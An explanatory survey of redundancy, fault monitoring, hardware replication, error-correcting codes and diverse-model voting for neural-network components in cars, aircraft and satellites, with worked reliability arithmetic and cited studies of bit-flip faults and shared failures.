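# Redundancy and health monitoring in safety-critical AI systems: architectures and their trade-offs

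## Faults in learned components and the basic ways to guard against them

Redundancy means giving a system more parts than it needs, so that it keeps working when some of them break. Health monitoring means checking the parts while the system runs. Engineers have long used both in aircraft, railways and industrial plants, which they call safety-critical because a malfunction can kill people. Designers of such systems now also use neural networks, for instance to find pedestrians in a camera image. A neural network is called a learned component because the constants in its arithmetic, the weights, are set by training on example data rather than by a programmer. Nobody can find all its mistakes before it goes into use, so designers add safeguards such as spare computers, second models, monitors, and simple controllers that take over in an emergency. Which safeguard helps depends on the type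 of fault.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is a cause, such as a flipped bit in memory or a gap in the training data. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is incorrect service at the output.

The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any link. A fault may lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and an error may disappear because the program overwrites the bad value before using it. The chain also continues upwards, since a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. A detector that misses a pedestrian has failed, but its failure is only a fault in the car. Whether the car fails too depends on what else is on board, and protective architecture is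 meant to keep a component's failure from causing the system to fail.

*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping large language model training running through hardware trouble, lists three possible outcomes for a hardware fault that reaches the program: no effect, a silently wrong result, or a crash. A crash has the advantage of being noticed.

"Error" can be confusing because it has a second meaning in machine-learning theory. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that it is the distance between the function the designers wanted and the one they got. This distance consists of approximation error (no choice of weights would reproduce the wanted function exactly), estimation error (the training data are only a sample of the world), and optimisation error (training settled on weights that are not the best for those data). In the vocabulary of Avižienis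 and colleagues, all of these would count as faults, because they are present in the weights when training ends and stay dormant until an image activates them.

### Three sources of trouble

A car might use a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. For each image, the network outputs a list of boxes, one per person found, each with a confidence score. If a box lies in the car's path, the car brakes.

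The hardware that runs a neural network can suffer random faults, such as when cosmic radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds the weights. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected single random bit flips into three widely used object detectors while the detectors processed street scenes and everyday photographs. Most flips had no effect, but between 0.4% and 4.2%, depending on the model and where the flip landed, silently changed the detections.

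The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Computers store a weight as a fraction and an exponent, and most trained weights are close to zero. Flipping the top bit of the exponent makes a tiny weight enormous, and the excess spreads through the later layers. In some models, the worst flips erased up to about 90% of the correct detections. In the detector YOLOv3, tested on everyday photographs, flips that corrupted the image at all added about 200 to 330 false boxes on average. Flips in the fraction bits had no relevant effect. These figures assume that a flip has already occurred, so they are not the failure rate of a car. A permanently stuck bit is worse than a single flip, because software that tracks objects across images can smooth over one bad frame but not a false object that persists. In YOLOv3, a weight with its top exponent bit stuck at 1 had a 96% chance of producing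 a persistent false object, which typically covered more than four fifths of the picture.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suffered an upset in cruise that slightly injured 22 people. Airbus concluded that a recent release of conventional flight-control software was susceptible to bit flips caused by radiation. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that the fix might affect about 6,000 jets. US accident investigators had not finished their work when Daniels reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Daniels, a software safety engineer, suspects that the new release contained a function that the other channels did not cross-check, but makes plain that this is a guess.

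The second source of trouble is the trained function itself, which can give the wrong answer for an image even when the computer carries out the network's arithmetic perfectly. A probable example comes from a test track where the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three cars towards a pedestrian dummy in the dark at 25 mph. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those road workers wear to be seen. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

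IIHS could not explain the result, and because the test exercised the whole braking system, including the sensors, it is not certain that the network was at fault. Other models share the weakness. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) tested four newer cars and found that high-visibility clothing at night had effects ranging from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. Overall night-time avoidance had risen from 0% in 2019 to 60%, but the cars still failed to avoid 40% of collisions.

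A gap in training is a systematic fault. Every car of a given make and model leaves the factory with the same weights and therefore the same gap, and installing a new computer does not remove it.

Finally, an attacker may deliberately make the detector fail. For example, someone could wear a jacket printed with a pattern computed so that the network returns no box for the wearer. Avižienis and colleagues class an attack as a malicious external fault, and note that it usually needs a vulnerability already inside the system. Here the vulnerability is the imperfection of the trained function, so malicious inputs overlap with the network's ordinary mistakes. But a weakness that normal traffic would trigger once in a billion images appears every time if an attacker chooses the image. Confidence scores may not expose the attack, because adversarial inputs can produce wrong answers with high confidence,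 as Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*.

Attackers can target the bits in a network's memory as well as its input images. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) contrasts random bit flips with deliberate ones, and cites earlier work in which an attacker cut a network's accuracy by up to 99% by flipping memory bits. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the networks of a production driver-assistance system for the most harmful bits to flip and the most harmful times to flip them. They found almost 30 times as many hazardous faults as the best competing method, including some that caused unintended acceleration. A network that tolerates random flips well on average may therefore still be vulnerable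 to deliberate ones.

### Why testing and proof leave a gap

It is hard to make the detector good enough through testing alone because safety standards allow so few failures. They assign each function an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must build it and how often it may fail. General industry uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL 1 to 4), the car industry uses ASIL A to D, and aviation uses Development Assurance Levels (DAL), which run from E up to A. At the top of these scales, a dangerous failure may occur about once in 10⁹ hours of operation, or about once in 114,000 years. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* contrasts this figure with the 99% accuracy that is considered excellent in ordinary machine learning.

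The comparison mixes failures per hour with mistakes per image, but the network still falls far short when both are expressed per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and a network with a 1% error rate gets 1,080 of them wrong. Most of these errors do no harm, but even if only one in a million led to a dangerous failure, there would be about one such failure per thousand hours, a million times the permitted rate.

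Showing the required failure rate by testing alone is also impractical, because it would take too long. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need e^(−λT) to fall to 0.05 at that rate, which takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. The weights would have to stay unchanged throughout, because retraining produces a different function and the earlier hours would no longer count in full.

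Formal verification avoids this wait by proving mathematically that a network has some property, but its scope is limited. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual contest between verification programs, calls neural network verification an open problem. Each task in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that every image x within a small distance ε of a given image x\* (‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε) receives the same label as x\*, so each new image needs its own proof.

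For the pedestrian detector, such a proof would show that faint noise cannot change the answer for one particular photograph. If that photograph shows somebody in a black sweater, the proof does not cover a person in reflective strips, because the difference is more than faint noise. Nobody can write "there is a pedestrian here" as a formula over pixels, so the verifier cannot check the property that matters most. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a guarantee about the network as a mathematical function need not hold when a real computer runs it, with rounding at every step. A bit flip after the proof also voids it, because the proof covers only the original weights. Proof works better where, unlike in perception, the input is a few numbers with a clear specification. Fenn and colleagues describe an aircraft collision-avoidance design that relies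 on such a proof.

### Wrong output and no output

A component can fail by delivering a wrong output, which aviation engineers call erroneous function, or by delivering no output, which they call loss of function. Loss of function is easier to detect. For example, if an object detector should produce a new list of bounding boxes every thirtieth of a second, a timer can detect when a list doesn't arrive.

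When a detector returns an empty list, it has still produced an output, which means "no pedestrians". If a pedestrian is present, that output is wrong, but it looks exactly like the correct output for an empty street, and a timer that checks for missing outputs won't catch it. Some hardware faults are easier to detect. In experiments by Qutub and colleagues, about 0.9% of bit flips in YOLOv3's intermediate values produced infinities or invalid numbers, which a simple check can find.

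Integrity here means that any output the system gives is correct. Availability means that correct service is there when the system needs it. Avižienis and colleagues remark that availability and safety can conflict. In an invented example, a detector gets 10 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor catches 9 of those errors but also rejects 50 correct outputs. Wrong outputs fall from 10 to 1, but missing outputs rise from 0 to 59. Because 50 of the missing outputs were correct, availability falls by 5 percentage points. A designer who cares more about continuity can loosen the monitor, or let a spare channel run alone when the main one stops, but the system will then pass on unchecked outputs.

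How well a system can tolerate losing a component's output depends on what the system does. If automatic braking switches itself off with a warning, an attentive driver can still control the car. In a driverless car on a motorway, losing the detector's output is an emergency.

### Three arrangements from aviation

Fenn and colleagues, from BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center, examined how the standard arrangements of aircraft design are each affected when the complicated part is a neural network.

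The simplest design is a single channel. A channel is one complete path from input to output that can perform a function by itself, such as from a camera through a network to the brakes. The network must then meet the whole safety requirement, with no backup if its output is wrong or missing. According to Fenn and colleagues, the field has no broadly accepted method for determining how often a learned component fails, or for showing that it was built rigorously enough. They mention one claim to the contrary, from a 2020 project of the European aviation regulator's AI task force and the company Daedalean, but object that the public version omits the explanation of the method. They would accept a single channel where little depends on it. A detector that only sounds a chime for a driver might qualify.

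A monitor guards against wrong output by watching the complicated function and either disconnecting its output or marking it invalid, so the system must be able to tolerate losing the function. In conventional systems, the monitor can be small and simple, and engineers can develop it more rigorously than the function it guards. Some of this advantage is lost when the function is a neural network. A simple check on the pedestrian detector can confirm that every box lies inside the image and has a positive width and height. This would catch some of the corruption that Qutub and colleagues produced, since certain bit flips created boxes of zero width or height, but the check would still accept an empty list of boxes. A better monitor has to recognise the conditions in which the network performs badly, and the more of them it covers, the harder it is to verify.

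A backup protects against loss of function by keeping a second channel ready to take over, perhaps with reduced performance, when the first one stops. In the basic design, the first channel must detect its own fault, withdraw and alert the second. A computer that crashes more or less does this, but a network that wrongly returns an empty list with high confidence triggers no handover. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned components can diagnose their own faults.

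The backup must also not fail for the same reason as the channel it replaces. In a common-cause failure, a single problem, such as a faulty shared power supply, a dirty camera or a gap in the training data, makes several channels fail together. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical channels protect against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware parts fail independently. Design faults that recur reliably call for channels that are designed separately. A second copy of the same detector would keep working if the first one's chip broke, but it would still miss the road worker.

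In practice, industry mostly combines the monitor and the backup. When the monitor flags the network's output as suspect, a conventional function takes over, instead of the system giving no output. False alarms also trigger this handover. With the hypothetical monitor above, the car would fall back on its simpler function for 59 of every 1,000 images, and 50 of those would be false alarms. Its designers would therefore have to show that the simpler function is safe when used that often, and that switching to it is safe too.

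## Replicating the hardware that runs the model

Replicating hardware is a good defence against random faults, because a cosmic ray that flips a bit in one chip almost never flips the same bit in the chip beside it. If two chips run the same pedestrian detector and their answers differ, a fault has occurred. The drawback is the price of the second chip, and much recent work tries to get nearly the same protection at lower cost. How much a designer can leave unprotected depends on how the error from a flipped bit spreads through the network.

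### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

Neutrons in the atmosphere cause most radiation upsets at ground level, according to *Single-Event Upsets in 3D Gaussian Splatting Rendering* (2026). A particle that strikes a chip deposits electric charge, and *V-ABFT* (2026) notes that the charge needed to flip a stored bit has fallen sharply as transistors have shrunk. Radiation is far harsher in space. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026), which describes a neural-network chip for satellites, cites an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, a network with 25 million 32-bit weights, which fill 8 × 10⁸ bits of memory, would have one weight bit flipped every two and a half days on average.

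The upset can hit a weight, an activation or the control logic. An activation is an intermediate number that one layer of the network passes to the next. A flipped bit in an activation normally affects only the current image, whereas one in a weight affects every image until the system reloads the weights. Control logic consists of the counters and switching circuits that determine which numbers the chip multiplies next. Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 bit flips into an unprotected controller, and most of the flips that had a visible effect produced wrong results rather than a hang. For example, a corrupted counter could end a loop early, making the chip skip part of the calculation and deliver the partial result as if it were complete.

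Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, calculate how far each bit of a weight or activation can throw the value off in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI chips. It has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and seven fraction bits m. The value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x, an error of 2|x|. Flipping one fraction bit changes x by at most half its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counted from 0, multiplies or divides x by 2^(2^p), which for the top bit (p = 7) is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Flipping that top bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. When an exponent bit flips from 1 to 0, the value shrinks towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the original value. Fixed-point formats have no exponent, so a flip cannot change a value as drastically. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) reports that flips in the high-order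 bits and the sign bit do the most damage in those formats.

Most bit flips do not change the output. Some occur in a circuit that is idle at that moment. Others flip a fraction bit and change a number only slightly, and the change disappears in a sum of many terms. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) points out that the last step of a classifier also hides small deviations, because only the highest score determines the answer.

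In experiments by Ko and colleagues, large language models lost accuracy at error rates two to three orders of magnitude lower than an image classifier did, probably because their layers carry an extreme value forward instead of averaging it away. When bit flips were confined to the top exponent bit and averaged only 0.15 per trial, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model still fell almost to chance in one trial in 100, so a single flip in the wrong place can be enough to cause this failure.

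Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without any sign of an error. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre graphics processor gate by gate, with one connection at a time stuck permanently at 0 or 1. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 in a hang or a detected error. Of the silently corrupted values, 51% had turned into zeros and only 1% were infinities or invalid numbers, which software can easily spot. Among the remaining values, fewer than 40% differed from the correct one by a single bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processing block's output.

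These percentages come from permanent defects in small arithmetic programs, so they do not apply to radiation striking a memory. But many studies of neural networks inject only single, evenly distributed bit flips, and a broken chip evidently causes much more than such flips.

### Running the calculation twice

In dual execution, two copies of the hardware receive the same input, do the same arithmetic and send their results to a comparator. If the results match, the system uses them. If they differ, the comparison doesn't show which copy is right, so the system has to stop, hand over to a backup or repeat the calculation. Repeating works for a transient fault, which will probably have gone by then. A cheaper variant runs the calculation twice on the same hardware, but *VAP* (2024) warns that this adds delay and can miss permanent defects, since the same broken circuit may corrupt both runs.

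Lockstep is the tightest form of dual execution. A second processor core runs the same program as the first, and a circuit compares the signals on their pins at every clock cycle (Wang, Guo and colleagues, *PEEK*, 2026). *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls lockstep the dominant mechanism for ASIL D, the strictest integrity level for cars. Chipmakers sell it in fairly small processors such as Arm's Cortex-R52. It is much less attractive for large, fast processors because it more than doubles area and power, and the wiring for a pin-by-pin comparison limits the clock speed.

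Wang and colleagues replace the second large core with several small ones. The large core runs the program and records its memory accesses and snapshots of the core's internal state. The small cores replay the segments between snapshots in parallel and check that each segment ends in the recorded state. This slowed the program by only about 2%. Earlier designs of this kind did not check the operating system's code. Leaving it unchecked put nearly all the embedded programs that Wang and colleagues tried below the 90% fault coverage that they give as the requirement for ASIL B, two levels below the top, even though this code took up only about 5% of the computing time in one set of tests.

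Most of a network's arithmetic runs on accelerators, which contain large grids of multipliers. Because a grid has many identical parts, a designer can pair them up instead of adding a second grid. *RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) does this in a matrix multiplication engine. In the engine's safe mode, two neighbouring rows of multipliers compute the same result, and a checker compares them before anything goes to memory. But all rows receive their weights over shared lines, so a weight corrupted on the way would cause the same error in both rows and pass the comparison. The design therefore adds parity bits to the weights, which record whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and each multiplier checks them on arrival.

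In the unprotected engine, 7.08% of injected faults caused a wrong result or a timeout. Protecting the data path cut this to 0.65% and added only 2.3% to the chip area. Most of the remaining failures disappeared only when Wiese and colleagues also duplicated the control logic, which brought the extra area to 25.2%. With both protections, one million injected faults produced no functional errors, although about one in eight forced the engine to repeat its work. This result supports an upper limit of roughly three failures per million faults.

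The extra area is small because the spare rows were already there, but safe mode runs at half speed. The experiment tested only one transient fault per run, always in the logic gates and never in the clock or reset lines, and Wiese and colleagues assumed that no second fault would occur during the repeat. A permanently broken multiplier would presumably fail the repeat as well, so the engine would detect the defect but be unable to recover from it.

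### Voting among three copies

Adding a third copy of the hardware lets a system keep running when one copy is faulty, instead of stopping. In this arrangement, called triple modular redundancy, all three copies compute the result and a voter outputs the one that at least two of them agree on. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed its use in computers in 1962.

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The voted result is wrong if two or three copies are wrong. There are three ways to choose a failing pair, and the third copy then works with probability 1 − p, which gives 3p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. Together:

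3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001, this is 0.000003 − 0.000000002, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A system of three copies that each fail once in a thousand cases therefore fails about once in 334,000. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because two wrong copies may disagree with each other, and the voter then finds no majority and can raise an alarm.

A comparing pair with the same p would also let very few wrong results through, at most p², or one in a million. But it would have to stop or retry whenever either copy was wrong, which has probability 2p − p², or about 0.002. That is about twice the probability that a single copy fails, so the third copy mainly improves availability.

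Tripling the hardware helps only while p, the probability that a given copy is wrong, is below one half. Above that, the majority is wrong more often than a single copy. A p of 0.001 is far below this threshold, but in a spacecraft that nobody can repair, the chance that a given copy has failed permanently keeps growing over the mission.

The calculation so far assumes a perfect voter. If the voter itself corrupts the output with probability q, the system's failure probability becomes q + (1 − q)(3p² − 2p³), or roughly q + 3p². If q is 0.0001, a tenth of the failure probability of one copy, the system fails with a probability of about 0.0001. Using three copies then reduces the failure probability by a factor of less than 10, instead of more than 300 with a perfect voter. Adding more copies would barely help. The voter has to be far more reliable than the copies it compares, or something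 else has to catch its errors.

### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes can repair errors in stored data and need much less extra memory than full copies. A common scheme adds seven check bits to each 32-bit word. Each check bit records the parity of a different selection of the data bits, so if one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it and the circuit flips it back. If two bits flip, the code detects the error but cannot correct it. Designers therefore often add a scrubber, which reads through the memory at intervals and corrects single errors before a second one occurs in the same word.

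Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues (2026), in *Who Checks the Checker?*, added protections one by one to a small microcontroller. Memory held more than 90% of its bits, so protecting the memory with a code cut the share of injected faults that caused failures from 12.54% to 0.35%, while adding 22% to the area. Triplicating the processor core brought the area to 1.66 times the original and reduced the failure rate for faults in registers outside the memory from 11.63% to 1.86%.

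They then injected faults directly into the outputs of the voters and of the circuits that decode the memory's error-correcting code, and 16.33% of these faults made the system fail. They responded by making the protections overlap. Each of the three cores encodes its own output before the vote, and the voter works on the encoded bits. If the voter corrupts a bit, the decoder downstream corrects it, and if an encoder fails, the other two cores outvote it. The failure rate dropped to 0.26%. With every active part protected, the chip took 2.71 times the original area, compared with 3.48 times for triplicating everything, and its maximum clock speed fell from 112 to 62 MHz. A few failures remained because three signals have to merge into one wire at the output pin, and nothing inside the chip can check the voter that merges them.

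The satellite accelerator of Tedeschi and colleagues combines all of these methods. Its grid of multipliers splits into two halves that perform the same calculation one clock cycle apart, so a disturbance that hits both at once affects different steps of the calculation. Codes protect the memory connection. The controller is small, but a fault in it can ruin the whole calculation, so the design triplicates it. This adds 240% to the controller's area but little to the accelerator's total area. When the two halves disagree, the chip restarts the current block of work.

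Injected faults produced wrong results in 6.5% to 7.6% of cases without protection and in 0.20% to 0.25% with it. Most of the remaining failures came from the voters and the code circuits, plus a few hangs that a watchdog timer could end. The protected chip is 15% larger and loses 48% of its throughput in safe mode. For work that tolerates occasional errors, such as filtering cloudy pictures, the halves can process different data, with a loss of about 5% in a typical layer. Tedeschi and colleagues injected only one transient fault per run, although they note that upsets of several bits at once are becoming more common as circuits shrink. They also counted any deviation in the stored numbers as wrong, so the figures do not measure how often a satellite would misread a picture.

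Error-correcting codes in memory cannot detect a multiplier's wrong result, because the memory stores that result correctly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes silent corruption as bypassing these codes. A checksum can detect arithmetic errors in matrix multiplication. To multiply matrices A and B, the chip adds a row to A that contains the sum of each column. After the multiplication, the extra row of the product should equal the column sums of the other rows. Rounding makes the two differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. *V-ABFT* adapts this tolerance to the variance of the data, aiming to catch exponent errors and let small fraction errors pass. Cano-Páez and colleagues add that such checks do not necessarily protect the weights, because the sums still agree if a weight was already wrong before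 the multiplication began.

### Protecting only the most critical parts

Since most bit flips do no harm, a designer can try to protect only the weights or layers where they would. One approach, which Tedeschi and colleagues review, injects faults into each layer in turn and triplicates only the layers where faults often change the final classification. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, instead select individual weights using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method originally meant to explain a network's decisions. This method divides the output score among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by layer back to the input, so that each weight receives a share. They then store three copies of the 1% of weights with the highest shares and take a majority vote.

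Soroush and colleagues kept three copies of only the most relevant 1% of the weights in AlexNet, an image classifier. Under injected faults, it lost at most 2% of its accuracy on handwritten digits. When they chose the 1% by size instead, accuracy fell below 30%. They put the extra memory at 1%, compared with 200% for keeping three copies of every weight, but two extra copies of 1% of the weights come to 2%.

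The choice of fault favors the method. The procedure flips bit 29 of a 32-bit weight, the second-highest exponent bit. In a typical weight, which is smaller than 1, that bit is already 1, so the flip divides the weight by 2⁶⁴ and in effect deletes it. Relevance is a sensible guide to which weights a network most needs to keep, but it is less obviously a guide to faults in the top exponent bit, where a flip can make even an unimportant weight extremely large. The study also injected no faults into activations or control logic, and it covered only two older image classifiers.

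Range restriction limits the extremely large numbers. *Ranger*, which Tedeschi and colleagues also review, first runs the network on sample data and records the usual range of values in selected layers. In operation, it replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. If a layer normally produces values between 0 and 20, a corrupted activation of 10³⁸ becomes 20, which is still wrong but no longer overwhelms the other values. The method needs no copies, but it cannot catch a wrong value inside the normal range, which usually includes zero. Half of the silently corrupted values in the graphics processor that Tung and colleagues studied were zeros.

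*RangeGuard* combines range restriction with an error-correcting code. Graphics memory typically reserves 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, too few to repair a fault that garbles 32 neighbouring bits, which one broken driver circuit in modern stacked memory can cause. Ko and colleagues use the same 16 bits to protect only the approximate size of each number:

1. When the chip writes a block, it assigns each value a short label for the range it falls in, computes check bits for the labels, and stores the data with the check bits but without the labels.
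2. When it reads the block, it works out the labels again from the data, and the check bits reveal any label that has changed.
3. It replaces the value behind a changed label with a representative value from the correct range.

In one version, this repairs two fully corrupted 32-bit values per block. It kept the language model Llama-3.2-1B working with one bit in a million flipped, whereas the unprotected model began to fail at about one in 10¹⁰. The slowdown in simulation was 0.008%. Ko and colleagues injected faults only into stored weights and activations, so the scheme does not cover a faulty multiplier or controller. They measured average accuracy on standard tests, which can stay high while individual answers change. Because the repaired value is approximate, a designer who also runs a second copy can no longer expect the two outputs to match bit for bit.

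Another way to reduce the overhead is to leave the network unprotected and check its output. Cano-Páez and colleagues trained a small second network to recognise, from the output scores alone, when a bit flip in a parameter has caused a misclassification. It adds about 1% or less to the number of parameters. For the image classifier ResNet-50, it caught 92% of the misclassifications and raised false alarms on 3.8% of correct answers. However, half of its test cases were misclassifications, whereas bit flips that change the answer would be extremely rare in a real car. If a healthy network triggered alarms at the same 3.8% rate, a camera taking 30 images a second would cause about one false alarm every second, and practically none of the alarms would be real. An exact comparison between two healthy copies does not produce these false alarms.

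### Identical copies repeat the same mistake

All these methods make sure that the hardware computes the trained function correctly, but they do not fix gaps in the function itself. When three copies of the detector all miss the road worker, their outputs agree, so the voter detects no error. The one-cycle delay between copies does not help, because the delayed copy performs the same calculations.

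The formula 3p² − 2p³ assumes that the copies fail independently, so it does not apply to mistakes in the trained function, which all the copies share. Suppose each copy suffers a hardware error with probability 0.001, and the trained function gives the wrong answer for 1% of images. Voting reduces the contribution from hardware errors to about 0.000003 but leaves the 1% unchanged. The system is then wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for a single copy.

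To reduce that 1%, at least one channel has to compute something different, for instance with other sensors, software or algorithms. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls this diversity.

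## Running several different models and combining their answers

Two different models may not make the same mistakes. In 1978, Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, which uses such differences in conventional software. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs all run on the same input, and a voter picks the result. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks that detect objects for a car. Running five detectors takes roughly the combined computing power of all five, and the benefit depends on how often they fail on the same objects.

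### Where the differences come from

Designers can vary the architecture, meaning how the network's layers are arranged and how it proposes bounding boxes. Nagao and Machida combine five detectors with different architectures: YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD. They also try varying the input instead, by running one detector on pictures from five cameras mounted side by side.

Designers can also vary the training data. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into halves and trained one copy of a network on each. One copy read 99.42% of the test digits correctly and the other 99.56%. Adding their output scores together gave 99.57%, about the same as the 99.58% from a single network trained on all the images. Splitting the data made the two copies differ, but it also left each with half as many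 images to learn from.

Models differ more when they use different algorithms or sensors. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, detects vehicles both by recognising patterns in a single camera image and by triangulating between several cameras. It also builds one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

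### Voting rules

Two detectors never draw exactly the same box, so a voter must match the boxes that refer to the same object before it can count votes. Nagao and Machida group boxes that have the same label and an overlap of at least 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size just reach this threshold if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

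The voter then applies one of three rules. Any-one voting keeps an object if at least one detector found it, majority voting requires about half the detectors, and unanimous voting requires all of them. For example, suppose three detectors examine one spot in a picture. If a pedestrian is there, each detector has a 10% chance of missing the person. If nobody is there, each has a 1% chance of reporting a pedestrian anyway. If the detectors err independently, the rules perform as follows:

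| Rule | Pedestrian missed | False pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% |

Any-one voting almost eliminates missed pedestrians but triples false detections, each of which may make the car brake unnecessarily. Unanimous voting reduces false detections but misses more pedestrians. Majority voting reduces both kinds of error, but it misses 28 times as many pedestrians as any-one voting.

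Two channels can't form a majority when they disagree, so a two-channel voter needs a third output, "undecided". Engineers have used this arrangement for decades where there is a safe response to disagreement. In the 1980s, for example, Swedish State Railways ran two different programs for the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the results differed.

Doran and Reif tested a voter that withholds its answer when two models disagree. They gave 10,000 handwritten digits to a fully connected network, which misread 151 of them, and to a convolutional network, which misread 42. The two networks gave the same right answer for 9,831 digits, gave the same wrong answer for 17, and disagreed on 152. Compared with the convolutional network alone, the voter stopped 25 wrong answers but also withheld 127 right ones. Its loss of availability, measured as the share of all cases in which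 it rejected a correct output, was therefore 1.27%.

If the two networks had failed independently, both would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 10,000 digits (10,000 × 0.0151 × 0.0042 ≈ 0.6). Instead, they gave the same wrong answer on 17 digits (0.17%). Two fully connected networks that differed only in numerical precision did much worse. Their individual error rates were 1.60% and 1.51%, and they gave the same wrong answer on 1.12% of digits.

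Adding the networks' scores, instead of comparing their final answers, avoids undecided outputs. For two convolutional networks of different precision, this raised the share of right answers from 99.33% to 99.63%. But the other 0.37% of answers were wrong and were passed on without warning, compared with only 0.21% when the voter compared answers. Adding scores therefore suits a system that must always have an answer, while comparing answers is better if the system can safely stop.

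### Why shared failures limit the benefit

If three channels fail independently, each with probability 0.001, a two-out-of-three system fails with probability about 3 in a million. If one in ten of each channel's failures instead hits all three channels at once, these shared failures have probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the voter can't correct them. Each channel also fails by itself with probability 0.0009, so two or more such failures coincide with probability about 3 × 0.0009², or 0.0000024. The total failure probability is 0.000102, or about 1 in 10,000.

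Voting still makes the system ten times less likely to fail than a single channel, but if the channels failed independently, it would be more than 300 times less likely to fail. Almost all the remaining failures are shared, so adding a fourth or fifth channel with the same weakness would barely help, and neither would reducing the failures that affect only one channel.

It might seem that separate teams, or separately trained models, would have few failures in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they should be expected to have many. They imagine all the versions that could be developed for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of those versions that fail on input x. Averaged over all inputs, θ is the failure probability p of a randomly chosen version. On any particular input, two versions chosen separately both fail with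 probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is then

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs between inputs. Independence would give only p², so it holds only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

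The gap is far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Suppose 99% of street images are easy and no detector fails on them, while the other 1% show people in unusual clothing and one detector in ten fails on each. A random detector then fails on 0.1% of images, the same p = 0.001 as before. The probability that at least two of three detectors fail is 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028 on a hard image and 0.00028 over all images, more than 90 times the figure under independence. The detectors in this example were developed independently and fail together only because the same images are hard for all of them.

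In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a system would need 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five. They also found cases in which adding versions makes failure more likely. If 60% of all possible versions fail on some input, a majority vote of three fails on it with probability 64.8%, and larger groups fail more often. In the IIHS test with reflective strips, two of the three cars did not slow for the dummy. A majority vote among their systems would therefore have missed it, while a rule to brake whenever any one system detected the dummy would have braked in nearly every run.

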